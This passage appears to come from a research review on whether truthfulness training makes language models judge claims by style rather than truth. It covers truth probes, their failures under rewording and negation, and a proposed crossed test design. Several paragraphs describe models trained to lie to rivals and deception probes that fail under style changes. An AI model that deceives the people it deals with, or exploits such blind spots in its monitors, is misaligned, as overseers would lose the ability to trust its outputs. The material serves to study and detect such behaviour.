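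In a smaller experiment, 50 people and agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024) chose criteria for judging Italian news sites. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. People then gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing, while the agents gave more weight to whether a site discloses its owners. This agrees with the claim by Wan, Wallace and Klein that people pay more attention to style than models do. But the agents chose their criteria before reading the pages, and those criteria may not have determined their verdicts.

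### Where the results agree and conflict

The sharpest conflict is over authority and formality.

| Change in wording | Du and colleagues: a statement against the model's memory | Wan, Wallace and Klein: one text against another |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a respected source | More persuasive than average | Scientific references had no effect or did harm |
| Formal language | More persuasive than average | Technical and objective rewrites had no effect or did harm |
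| Strong confidence | No significant difference | No effect or did harm |

The medical study's finding about authority matches that of Du and colleagues. One explanation is that a source has more influence when it directly supports a short claim. "According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London" gives the model only a claim and its source to evaluate. In a 365-word extract, the model also has arguments to compare, and references are a small part of the text. The age of the models could matter too, since Wan, Wallace and Klein tested models from 2023.

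The studies' results are more consistent on confidence. Words like "definitely" didn't make EoBench statements significantly more persuasive, and confident rewrites didn't help documents win. The automated judges that graded answers also tended to rate plain statements above emphatic ones, and many scored hedged statements lower, which fits the weak effect of "might" in EoBench. Comparing hedged truths with emphatic statements could therefore make the penalty for hedging look smaller than it is, so plain statements are a better baseline for developers worried about that penalty.

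There is less evidence about casual writing. Results for informal statements in EoBench were about average, but the examples use slang such as "totally" and "duh", and a model may respond differently to misspellings or dialect. Kanaan and colleagues added spelling mistakes to false notices, but always alongside other scam cues, so the effect of spelling alone is unknown.

Only the studies of entertainment news and of news outlets here measured false rejections. In both, some models rejected much more true or reliable material than others, and the errors were more common for particular subjects or publishers. Training on reworded articles, as SheepDog does, probably wouldn't correct this, because rewording leaves the subject and the publisher's reputation unchanged.

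## Whether a model's internal signal for truth survives rewording

If rewording a claim changes a model's verdict, the model may have failed to recognise the fact in its new wording, or it may have recognised the fact but still answered according to style. Researchers can't tell which happened from the verdict alone, so some use a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to detect a property such as truth.

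### How a truth probe works

As a language model reads a statement, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. To train a truth probe, researchers run the model on statements labelled true or false and record the activations at the last token, when the model has processed the whole statement. They then fit a classifier that predicts the labels from these numbers. The model itself doesn't change. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a simple linear version:

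probability that the statement is true = σ(w · (h − m))

Here h is the list of activations, m is its average over the training statements, and σ turns a score into a probability, as it does in a reward model. Training sets the weights w, which researchers call a truth direction.

A high AUC on new statements proves that the activations contain information that separates the true statements from the false ones, but that information might not be about truth. Probes learn from labelled claims, as models do in truthfulness training, so they can pick up the same shortcuts. Namjoo and colleagues trained truth probes on TruthfulQA answers, and the probe for Llama did much worse than guessing when the styles of the true and false answers were swapped.

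One safeguard is to measure how well the wording alone predicts the labels. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on short sequences of letters and words from 11 sets of statements commonly used for probing. The classifiers scored close to 50% on most sets but 97% to 99% on two that compare numbers, so a probe that scores 99% on those two sets reveals little about the model.

A high AUC also doesn't prove that the model uses the information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares this to a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, even though people don't use that information to find their way.

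### Probes that learn something other than truth

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on the model LLaMA 30B with statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions. A probe of the last layer was 83% accurate on scientific facts, which were not in the training data. Its accuracy fell to 41% on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They then added the original scientific facts to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53%.

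Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a property that correlated with truth in the training data. Their candidates include being true and commonly believed, and being true and written in the style of Wikipedia. A probe that had learned the Wikipedia property would do well on encyclopedic sentences but reject the same facts in a casual post.

Poulis and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy on negated sentences also depends on the layer it is trained on. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of this kind. But on negated sentences, the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false sentence above every true one. Probes at the middle layers worked well on both kinds.

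A model of activations by Bürger and colleagues, which Poulis and colleagues use, helps explain this reversal:

activations = average + t · g + t · p · q

Here t is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a positive sentence and −1 for a negated one. The direction g represents truth in general, while q represents truth with its sign flipped in negated sentences. If every training sentence is positive, g and q always have the same sign, so the probe learns their sum. Its score on negated sentences is then proportional to t · (|g|² − |q|²), which has the wrong sign if q is stronger than g. In Llama-3.1-8B, q was stronger in the early layers and g in the later ones. This sign error therefore can't fully explain the results of Levinstein and Herrmann, who probed layers near the end of an older model.

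A similar ambiguity can make a model seem to have lost the truth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) used a game in which the prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite. In conversations with allies, the true answer is always the prescribed one, so a probe trained only on these can't tell the two apart. With rivals they are always opposites, which means that

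AUC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUC for the true answer

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 when used to detect the truth in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the truth despite the first probe's low score. However, the second probe had about twice as much training data, and it may have been reading a stored copy of the value given in the prompt.

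The same problem would arise if all the true statements in a probe's training data were formal and all the false ones informal. Adding formal falsehoods and informal truths would help here too.

Jayabahu also tested whether the direction that revealed the truth could change the model's answers. Adding it to the activations, at the layers and strengths tested, made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. A direction can therefore be excellent for reading the truth and have almost no effect on what the model says, although the model may still use the information.

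### Retraining the probe on altered text

When a probe trained on ordinary text fails on altered text, the model may still represent truth, but in a form the probe wasn't trained to detect. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) accounted for this by training a new probe on each altered version of the text. If the new probe also does badly, truth has become harder to extract from the model's activations.

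They tested ten models from the OLMo, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on four datasets, including TruthfulQA, MMLU and a collection of simple true and false statements. They added typos and stray punctuation, negated the statements, translated them into French and Spanish, or reordered the words to resemble the speech of Yoda in *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). They used three methods to measure how well each model separated true statements from false ones. Two were probes, one linear and one a small neural network. The third was to ask the model whether the statement was true and compare the probabilities it gave to the two answers.

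To measure how unfamiliar each version was, Haller and colleagues used perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity would be 10. The researchers then fitted a straight line to AUC against average perplexity. A slope of zero means unfamiliar wording doesn't affect AUC, and a more negative slope means AUC falls faster as perplexity rises.

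On the simple statements, all three methods started with an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B, and AUC fell as perplexity rose. The slope was about −0.45 for the two probes and −0.64 for the model's own answers. AUC also fell for other models, with slopes from −0.07 for Gemma-3-4B to −1.53 for Llama-3.1-70B with the neural-network probe.

Haller and colleagues also looked at only the MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly in their usual form. The truth signal's AUC was higher on these questions than on the full set, but it fell about as fast when the wording changed. A model can therefore pass an ordinary knowledge test even though its internal signal for the same facts weakens under small changes in wording.

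Unlike the other changes, negation reverses the claim and therefore its correct label. When Haller and colleagues retrained the neural-network probe on negated statements, its AUC was almost the same as on the originals. This suggests that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found came from what their probes had learned, and that the model's activations still differed between true and false negated statements.

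Haller and colleagues conclude that models' internal signals for truth depend on a statement's superficial resemblance to their training text. However, a typo in a name or number can obscure the fact being tested, which would lower AUC even if the model's knowledge were perfectly stable. Translation lowered AUC sharply without raising perplexity, so unfamiliar text can't explain every drop. The neural-network probe was much more fragile on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model than on smaller ones, while the models' own answers became slightly more robust with size. A probe that fails may therefore be missing information that the model can still use.

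These changes also differ from the ones that matter most for judging by style, such as hedging and informal wording. Both are common online, so a model may find "pretty sure octopuses have three hearts" quite predictable. Typos can make text informal, but Haller and colleagues didn't test hedging or natural paraphrases, which are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning.

Retraining also has a drawback, because each new probe may rely on different information. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 14 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. Probes retrained for each version had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000 in conversations with rivals, while a single probe used for all of them ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. On one version, both probes were perfect with allies, but with rivals the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the single probe 0.986. Keeping one probe isn't always better,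 though. When the model had to work out the secret value instead of reading it in the prompt, an unchanged probe fell as low as 0.282 in a case where retrained probes reached 1.000.

### Paraphrases and changes of style

Ordinary paraphrases can also make a probe fail. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. Probes distinguished the two copies by their activations with an AUC of at least 0.9997. When Zolfaghari replaced words in the questions, changed their structure, or translated them into another language and back, AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, little better than guessing.

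This fall supports only limited conclusions, because the probes were separating two fine-tuned versions of a model rather than true and false statements within one model. Probes can detect traces of fine-tuning itself. In a control experiment, they also achieved AUCs of 0.99 to 1.00 at telling apart two versions fine-tuned on random data unrelated to honesty.

The probes also transferred well to MMLU questions, with AUCs above 0.99 for four of the five models, so their failure on paraphrases of familiar questions is odd. Zolfaghari notes that the models in the paraphrase test may have had different fine-tuning settings from those in the main experiment, which might account for part of the fall. Zolfaghari didn't retrain the probes on paraphrases, so it is unclear whether the information had disappeared or only changed form.

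In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes that detect deception in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes' AUC was at least 0.998 on ordinary text but fell sharply under eight changes of style. After retraining on text in several styles, the probes averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they hadn't seen. The models' activations therefore still contained the information needed to detect deception, and the original probes had failed because their training data was too narrow.

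Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing style, although detecting deception isn't the same as recognising a false claim. It also suggests a way to reconcile the results. Changes of style may leave the signal largely intact but cause errors in a probe trained on only one style, while typos and strange word order may weaken the signal itself.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* gives a similar explanation of why deception probes fail on new tasks. The directions a probe weights most heavily seem to represent surface features of its training data, while the directions that transfer seem to represent the difference between honesty and deception more abstractly.

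### Evidence for a shared truth direction

The main evidence for a stable signal comes from probes that work on statements quite different from those they were trained on. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that truth directions in Llama 2 models transferred between subjects and sentence structures. Garg compared their published results with classifiers trained on wording alone. The table gives the accuracy of both, with probe results for the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models.

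| Training statements | Test statements | Wording alone | Probes (13B, 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | Spanish–English translations | 49% | 97%, 97% |
| Cities, positive and negated | Negated translations | 50% | 96%, 99% |
| Cities, positive only | Negated cities | 35% | 75%, 37% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7%, 55% |

A probe trained on comparisons of numbers can't have learned the wording of true statements about Spanish vocabulary, so the first two results are strong evidence that different subjects share a signal. Garg calculates how much of the possible improvement over wording the probe achieves, which for the first row is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94%. The last two rows show that the same method can fail badly when the training statements all have one form, even if the subject stays the same.

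Training on both positive and negated statements helps avoid this. *Social Priors* (2026) used the method of Bürger and colleagues to find one truth direction in Qwen3-32B, which separated true from false perfectly among both positive and negated statements. The paper then applied that direction unchanged to 15 models, including fine-tuned versions, and its AUC on 200 new statements ranged from 0.94 to 1.00. Fine-tuning can therefore leave a truth signal largely intact, at least in this model family.

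Poulis and colleagues found that probes for truth transferred less well when the model had to count or combine several results. The probes also began to detect truth in later layers for arithmetic than for simple facts. Telling the model to assess whether a statement was correct changed the truth direction, and could make it transfer better between factual tasks. A truth signal may therefore be stable for well-known facts but weak for claims that require several steps of reasoning.

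These studies mostly used short, plain sentences. They show that a truth signal can survive a change of subject or the addition of "not", but they provide little evidence about whether it survives hedging, slang or a confident tone.

### Knowledge that doesn't reach the verdict

A model's answers can change while its internal truth signal barely moves. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama-3.3-70B to play historical figures, such as Darwin, and probed its activations on false claims that those figures would have believed. After fine-tuning on 300 questions answered in character, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but the probe's readings for the false claims rose by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

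A more intensive form of character training raised the readings by 0.12, and the model then stood by the false claims 62% of the time when challenged. By contrast, in a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning, the readings for false claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28. So fine-tuning can change what a model says with or without much change in its truth signal.

Measuring a model's internal truth signal alongside its verdict could help explain why it judges by style. Suppose a model rejects a true claim when it is hedged, but a well-tested probe still classifies the underlying claim as true. The problem would then seem to be how the model uses its knowledge, and training on claims in varied styles might teach it to use that knowledge more consistently. If the probe's output also changed, even after the probe was retrained on varied styles, the knowledge itself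 might be tied to particular wording, and training only the final verdict would likely help less.

Hedges complicate this comparison because they also weaken the claim. A probe could give different readings for a hedged claim and a plain one because their meanings differ, even if the model's knowledge is stable. Changes in formality are easier to interpret.

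## A test that separates judging by style from judging by truth

To test whether truthfulness training teaches a model to judge claims by style, researchers could give it the same claims in several styles, before and after the training, and measure how much its verdicts depend on truth and how much on style. Published studies have used each part of this test, but none seems to have combined them.

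### Crossing truth with style

The simplest test sorts claims into four groups: true and confident, true and hedged, false and confident, and false and hedged. A model that judges by style and one that judges by truth both accept true confident claims and reject false hedged ones. They disagree about true hedged claims and false confident ones, so a test set needs plenty of these.

Each fact should appear in all four cells, so that the cells don't differ in subject or difficulty. Researchers can make the false version by swapping the answer for a wrong one of the same kind, as Du and colleagues did. Small edits like this have exposed shortcuts before. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues edited test examples from 10 datasets, usually changing the correct label, and models' scores fell by up to 25%. A set of about 1,000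 edited examples took roughly a week of one person's work. Gardner and colleagues advise editors not to check a model's answers as they write, because the set would then reflect that model's particular weaknesses.

Edits that change the truth of a claim test whether the verdict changes when it should. A test for style also needs edits after which the verdict should stay the same. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured both for LLM judges:

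S = share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same

R = share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes

A judge that accepts every claim has an S of 100% and an R of 0%, so it would look perfect on S alone. Chen and colleagues asked seven judges whether scientific sentences overstated the evidence. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits, such as a change to more formal wording, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that made a sentence overstate the evidence.

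*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on right and wrong answers, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings. It compares every right version with every wrong one. In the hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward, one of the best reward models at the time, was 70.1% accurate overall but only 46.6% accurate on the hard comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. In a test of truthfulness training, the equivalent hard comparisons would pair true hedged claims with false confident ones.

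### Four cells of 100 claims

Suppose a researcher tests a model on 100 claims in each cell. The table shows how many it accepts, with invented numbers.

| | True, confident | True, hedged | False, confident | False, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 85 | 40 | 35 |
| After training | 90 | 55 | 38 | 5 |

If all the true claims in a test are confident and all the false ones are hedged, the test covers only the outer two columns. Accuracy then rises from (90 + 65) / 200 = 77.5% to (90 + 95) / 200 = 92.5%, and the training looks successful. Across all four cells, accuracy rises only from 75.0% to 75.5%. On just the true hedged claims and false confident ones, it falls from 72.5% to 58.5%.

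Two differences summarise what happened:

effect of truth = acceptance of true claims − acceptance of false claims

effect of style = acceptance of confident claims − acceptance of hedged claims

Training raises the effect of style from 5 to 34 points, making the model far more sensitive to hedging. The effect of truth barely changes, going from 50 to 51 points.

Even with balanced test data, the researcher needs to analyze each style separately. The model's threshold (c) for hedged claims rises from −0.33 to +0.76, while its threshold for confident claims stays at about −0.5. Pooling the two styles hides this difference. The pooled d' (discrimination) goes from 1.47 to 1.39 and the pooled c from −0.42 to +0.10, which makes the model seem warier of all claims.

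A test of this size would detect the change in the effect of style but could miss a moderate change in the effect of truth. If every verdict were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 18 to 40 points for the 29-point rise in the effect of style, and from about −10 to +12 points for the one-point rise in the effect of truth. Testing four times as many claims would halve the width of both intervals.

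Gardner and colleagues also suggest a stricter measure, which counts a model as right about an example only if it gets every version right. Researchers would have to report this separately, because the totals in the table show only that, after training, the model judges somewhere between 2% and 55% of facts correctly in all four versions.

### Why hedging is harder to vary than tone

A hedged sentence makes a weaker claim than a plain one, so a label that fits "octopuses have two hearts" may not fit "octopuses might have two hearts".

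Chen and colleagues ran into this problem when they designed their test. They first listed added hedges among the harmless edits, then took them off the list because a hedge changes the strength of a claim. Their annotators' judgments support that decision. In 48 of 58 cases, most annotators agreed that removing a hedge made a claim stronger than the evidence supported. In 54 of 55 cases, most agreed that more formal wording left the claim unchanged.

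Pairs of answers meant to have the same content can still differ in content. In one pair of interview answers from Kharchenko and colleagues, the hedged candidate says that Big-O notation, which describes how an algorithm's running time grows, is used "mainly" for the worst case. The confident candidate drops "mainly" and adds that the notation helps engineers evaluate performance. Asked for their greatest strength, the hedged candidate names "one of my strengths", which doesn't quite answer the question. The seven models graded hedged answers 0.41 to 1.30 points lower than confident ones, and content differences like these may explain part of that gap.

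*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews two uses of hedges that linguists have described. George Lakoff wrote in 1973 that hedges make the boundaries of a category fuzzier or sharper, as in "a tomato is sort of a vegetable". In Bruce Fraser's 2010 account, hedges show how committed a speaker is to a statement. Only hedges that show commitment belong in a test of style, because "sort of" changes the claim itself.

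A test can avoid this difficulty by fixing the proposition the model judges and putting the hedge in the speaker's framing. The model reads that someone wrote, "I'm not certain, but I believe octopuses have three hearts," and then answers, "Is it true that octopuses have three hearts?" The question and its correct answer are the same for the hedged, plain and confident versions. Du and colleagues used this arrangement for false statements, and it would work equally well for true ones.

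The speaker's doubt is still weak evidence, so a model that has no information about octopuses has some reason to accept the hedged claim less often. The researchers assigned the hedges at random, but the model has no way to detect that. In an extra condition, they could tell the model that a computer chose the opening words at random. A model that uses hedges as evidence should then disregard them, while one that has learned to reject hedged claims out of habit would probably keep rejecting them. A model might also keep rejecting them because it fails to apply what it was told, so this condition can support a conclusion but not establish it.

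A model that stopped noticing hedges would also be at fault, so researchers could also ask it how sure the writer was. Chen and colleagues tested judges on whether a sentence overstated its evidence. When an edit removed a hedge, the judges changed their verdict in only 21% of cases, the lowest rate for any of the seven kinds of meaningful edit. A model could therefore penalise hedges when it judges truth but overlook them when it judges overstatement, where they matter.

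### Hedging, confidence and register

If the hedged claims in a test are casual and the confident ones formal, researchers can't tell which feature changed the model's verdict. They can avoid this by varying confidence and formality separately.

| | Formal | Casual |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | "I am not certain, but I believe that octopuses have three hearts." | "not sure tbh but i think octopuses have three hearts" |
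| Plain | "I am writing to say that octopuses have three hearts." | "btw octopuses have three hearts" |
| Emphatic | "I am entirely certain that octopuses have three hearts." | "100% sure octopuses have three hearts" |

Each style has a true and a false version, so every fact has 12 versions and 100 facts need 1,200 prompts. Comparing the hedged and emphatic rows with the plain row shows the effects of hedging and confidence, respectively. The plain baseline is necessary because several automated judges rated emphatic answers below plain ones. The casual versions also have to keep the number exact, since "like three hearts" could mean roughly three.

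Each kind of framing needs several wordings. Du and colleagues wrote ten templates for each of their 19 forms. Some of the test's hedges should be absent from the training data, so that the test measures the model's response to hedging and not just to familiar phrases.

Designs with many more combinations are feasible. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how language models evaluate sources, crosses six ways of presenting information with the sources' opinions, their conflicts of interest and the standing of an authority, for 2,304 combinations. Truthfulness researchers could add genre in the same way.

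### Checking that rewrites keep the content

Templates work for single sentences, but researchers usually need a language model to rewrite longer texts, and it may change more than the style. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) noticed in *RATE* that GPT-4o almost always corrected typos when it rewrote a text, whatever it was supposed to change. Researchers who compare a casual original with a formal rewrite therefore measure the combined effect of formality and corrected typos.

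Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting the text twice. For a text that starts out casual, the calculation would be

effect of formality = score of the formal rewrite − score of that rewrite made casual again

Both versions have now been through the rewriting model, so corrected typos no longer distinguish them. Comparing them gives the right answer on average if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score doesn't depend on the style. This method could have helped in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, which compared each original article with a single rewrite. Researchers could have turned the hard-news versions back into entertainment news and compared the two rewritten versions, though this would still fail if the second rewrite removed further details.

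People should check a sample of the rewrites without knowing which version is the original. Chen and colleagues used three annotators and excluded any kind of edit on which the annotators agreed less than 75% of the time. This caught a fault in the rewrites that were only supposed to make sentences longer, where the model had added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. In 67% of the first batch of 46, most annotators judged that the padding had changed the strength of the claim. Revising the instructions three times didn't stop the model from doing this, but automatically filtering for a fixed list of phrases cut the rate to 11%.

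Failed rewrites can also reveal which claims are false. When Wan and colleagues asked Llama 3 to rewrite texts in the voice of a particular kind of person, it often refused to rewrite the false ones and explained that they contained misinformation. A classifier trained on data that included these refusals could learn to recognise them. Researchers should therefore rewrite true and false claims in the same way, and discard every version of a fact if any one of them fails.

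### A style-only baseline

A classifier given only the style of each claim should score about 50% on the test data, because every style is equally common among true and false claims. If it scores higher, the design is flawed because style still predicts truth. On the training data, the same classifier's score shows how strongly style predicts the labels, and so how much a model could gain by learning to judge by style.

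Chen and colleagues used three such baselines. One used only the length of the text, another used ten simple measures such as punctuation and the rate of hedging words, and a third used short sequences of characters. On four public sets of paired answers, the best baseline matched 55% to 67% of the labels. The lowest figure was for RM-Bench, which crosses correctness with style. This is good evidence that crossing the two makes labels harder to predict from style.

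Restricting a feature can work less well than balancing it. According to Chen and colleagues, RewardBench's designers kept the preferred answers in that test, another one for reward models, from being longer than the rejected ones. As a result, a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. A developer who removed every hedge from the false claims in a training set could create a similar problem, because only true claims would still contain hedges.

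The baseline has to receive claims the same way the model does, singly or in pairs, because some differences only show up when two texts are side by side. Researchers should also keep all versions of a fact together, in either the training set or the test set, or the baseline may recognise the fact. Finally, they can shuffle the labels and retrain the baseline to see what score chance alone produces.

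A baseline that uses sequences of characters can pick up some content as well as style. If "London" were always a wrong answer, the baseline could predict the label from that word. The test can prevent this by using each answer in both a true claim and a false one, such as "London is the capital of the United Kingdom" and "London is the capital of France."

### Claims the model knows and claims it doesn't

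A model could produce the totals in the four-cell example even if style never overrode what it had learned. Suppose it has learned half of the facts. The table divides each cell into 50 claims about facts it has learned and 50 about facts it hasn't.

| | True, confident | True, hedged | False, confident | False, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, before training | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Known, after training | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
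| Unknown, before training | 40 | 35 | 40 | 35 |
| Unknown, after training | 40 | 5 | 38 | 5 |

These numbers add up to the same totals as before. The model makes no mistakes about claims it knows, and training has taught it to judge the rest by whether they are hedged. That would be sensible if hedged claims were usually false where the model will be used. Even so, it would reject 45 of the 50 true claims that a careful speaker hedged and the model couldn't check. If style had an equally large effect on known facts, training would have worsened judgments the model could have got right.

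To find out which facts a model knows, researchers can ask about each one several times in neutral wording and count it as known if every answer is right. They should ask about both the true and the false version, because a model that always answers "yes" would get every true version right. The questions used to identify known facts also have to be separate from the ones that measure the effect of style. Otherwise a lucky guess would count as knowledge, and a later wrong guess would look like a loss of that knowledge. Training can add or damage knowledge, so researchers need to repeat the knowledge check after training and report results for facts that the model knew both times.

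### Repeated runs and habits of answering

Models sometimes change their verdicts on identical text, even at a temperature of 0, the setting that should make answers most repeatable. When Chen and colleagues asked for the same grade twice at this setting, the seven judges repeated it between 41% and 100% of the time. A study of style therefore needs to measure how often verdicts change for identical prompts, and run all versions of a claim in the same session. Chen and colleagues also note that services offering many models may run the same model at different levels of numerical precision, so researchers should fix the provider as well as the model.

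A model may also have learned to say "no" instead of learning to doubt claims. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates answering habits from judgments by asking the same question in two forms that differ in one respect. In a test of truthfulness, the forms could be "Is it true that octopuses have three hearts?" and "Is it false that octopuses have three hearts?" A model with a habit of saying "no" would reject the claim in the first form and accept it in the second. The study also varies the labels for the two answers, using "A" and "B" and 13 other pairs, including numerals, symbols and the words for "yes" and "no" in four languages.

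Some models will decline to answer, and training may make them decline hedged claims more often. Sadi and colleagues exclude these refusals from their error rates and report separately how many questions each model answered. Without that count, a model that refused to judge hedged claims could appear to have no bias.

A regression can then estimate the separate changes:

log-odds of acceptance = aᵢ + b·T + c·K + A·(d + e·T + f·K)

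The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of acceptance to the chance of rejection. T is +½ for a true claim and −½ for a false one, K is +½ for a confident claim and −½ for a hedged one, and A is 0 before training and 1 after it. The term aᵢ accounts for the model accepting claims about some facts more readily than others. The coefficient d is the change after training in the model's general readiness to accept claims, e is the change in the effect of truth, and f is the change in the effect of style.

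Allowing for differences between facts matters because those differences can be very large. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, a question one standard deviation harder than average had about 16 times the odds of a wrong answer. Versions of the same fact also aren't independent evidence, so researchers can estimate uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole facts at random, with all their versions, and measuring how much the results vary.

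### Attributing the change to training

If the effect of style rises after training, the styles in the training data may not be the cause. Fine-tuning on thousands of short verdicts could change how a model treats hedges even if the data were perfectly balanced. To find out, researchers can train copies of one model on the same facts and vary only how closely style matches truth:

effect of the correlation = effect of style after correlated training − effect of style after balanced training

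In the four-cell example, the effect of style rises by 29 points, from 5 to 34. If a copy trained on balanced data ended at 8, the correlation would account for 26 of those points. If it ended at 30, the correlation would account for only 4, and most of the rise would have another cause.

Yang and colleagues used this kind of comparison in their study of needless web searches. One cue was a label that looked like a web index entry. Adding it to school mathematics problems raised the search rate by 0.1 points in the untrained model, by 1.4 points in a model trained without the cue, and by 39.2 points in a model trained with the cue on factual questions. Nearly all the effect therefore came from the link between the cue and factual questions.

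Researchers should also train copies at several strengths of correlation, for example with hedges on 50% of the false claims and 50% of the true ones, then 60% and 40%, and so on up to 100% and 0%. If the model learns to judge by style from the labels, the effect should grow with the correlation, either steadily or above a threshold like the one Yang and colleagues found.

Some copies of the model should be trained on data with the correlation reversed, so that hedges appear mostly in true claims. If these copies then rate hedged claims as more likely to be true than confident ones, the training labels must be the cause, because neither an existing preference for confident prose nor a general side effect of fine-tuning would produce that result.

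Balanced training data is also a possible remedy, and a study of language inference suggests how well it might work. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), people revised SNLI examples so that their labels changed. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 69% on the original test, but 44% when retrained on a mix of original and revised examples, because the revisions had removed much of the link between the hypothesis's wording and the label. The paper also compares classifiers that saw both sentences and learned from equal numbers of examples. Training on the mix instead of only on originals raised accuracy on revised examples from 55.4% to 67.1%, but lowered it from 77.8% to 73.5% on original examples, where the old shortcuts still worked.

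Balance can create a narrower problem if every false claim contains the same kind of error. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that people who make minimal edits may rely on simple patterns and change only some of the features that determine a label. If every false claim in a training set were a true one with a different name or number, a model might learn to check names and numbers and miss false statements about causes.

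Each condition needs several training runs because results can vary widely between runs. Kanaan and colleagues trained each version of their models three times. When they didn't ask for a credibility rating first, training on both kinds of notice lowered Llama's rate of harmful actions by an average of 27 points compared with the control, but the 95% interval across runs ranged from a 62-point fall to an 8-point rise.

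The same approach could test whether a bias passes from a reward model to the language model trained with it. Researchers would train two copies of a language model with reward models that differ only in how they score hedges, then give both copies the crossed test.

### Telling the patterns apart

The table shows how the main possibilities would look for a model that started from the same position as in the example. The numbers, again invented, are how many claims out of 100 the model accepts.

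| | True, confident | True, hedged | False, confident | False, hedged | Effect of truth | Effect of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 85 | 40 | 35 | 50 | 5 |
| Style reliance | 90 | 55 | 38 | 5 | 51 | 34 |
| General distrust | 68 | 59 | 15 | 12 | 50 | 6 |
| Genre distrust: celebrity news | 68 | 59 | 15 | 12 | 50 | 6 |
| Genre distrust: other genres | 90 | 85 | 40 | 35 | 50 | 5 |
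| Real improvement | 95 | 92 | 15 | 12 | 80 | 3 |

If training teaches the model to judge claims by style, the effect of style grows and the effect of truth barely changes. If training makes the model more distrustful in general, acceptance falls in every cell, but both effects stay almost the same because the model's threshold has moved by the same amount for all claims. If training makes the model better at judging truth, the effect of truth grows without an increase in the effect of style.

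A model that distrusts one genre looks generally distrustful within that genre and unchanged elsewhere, so averaging over genres would make it look mildly distrustful of everything. Researchers can identify genre distrust by varying the style within each genre. If the model rejects true celebrity news as often in sober prose as in lively prose, the tone isn't the reason. The reason might still be the subject rather than the genre, so researchers would also need to present the same claims in a different type of publication.

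Training could easily increase the effects of both truth and style. Suppose a trained model accepts 96 true confident claims, 80 true hedged ones, 30 false confident ones and 5 false hedged ones. Its accuracy has risen from 75% to about 85%, and the effect of truth from 50 to about 70 points. But the effect of style has also risen, from 5 to about 20 points, and the model rejects more true hedged claims than before. A developer might reasonably prefer this model to the untrained one, although people who hedge true claims would be worse off.

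Percentages can mislead when a cell is close to 0% or 100%. A model that accepts 99% of true confident claims has almost no room to accept more, so the effect of style can shrink merely because the model has become more accurate. Log-odds and thresholds are less affected, so researchers should check that a pattern also appears on those scales.

### What the test would miss

Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can reveal a fault in a model but can't prove it has none. A model might pass a test of hedging, confidence and register and still judge claims by dialect, spelling or message length. It might also judge by something other than style, such as a publisher's reputation.

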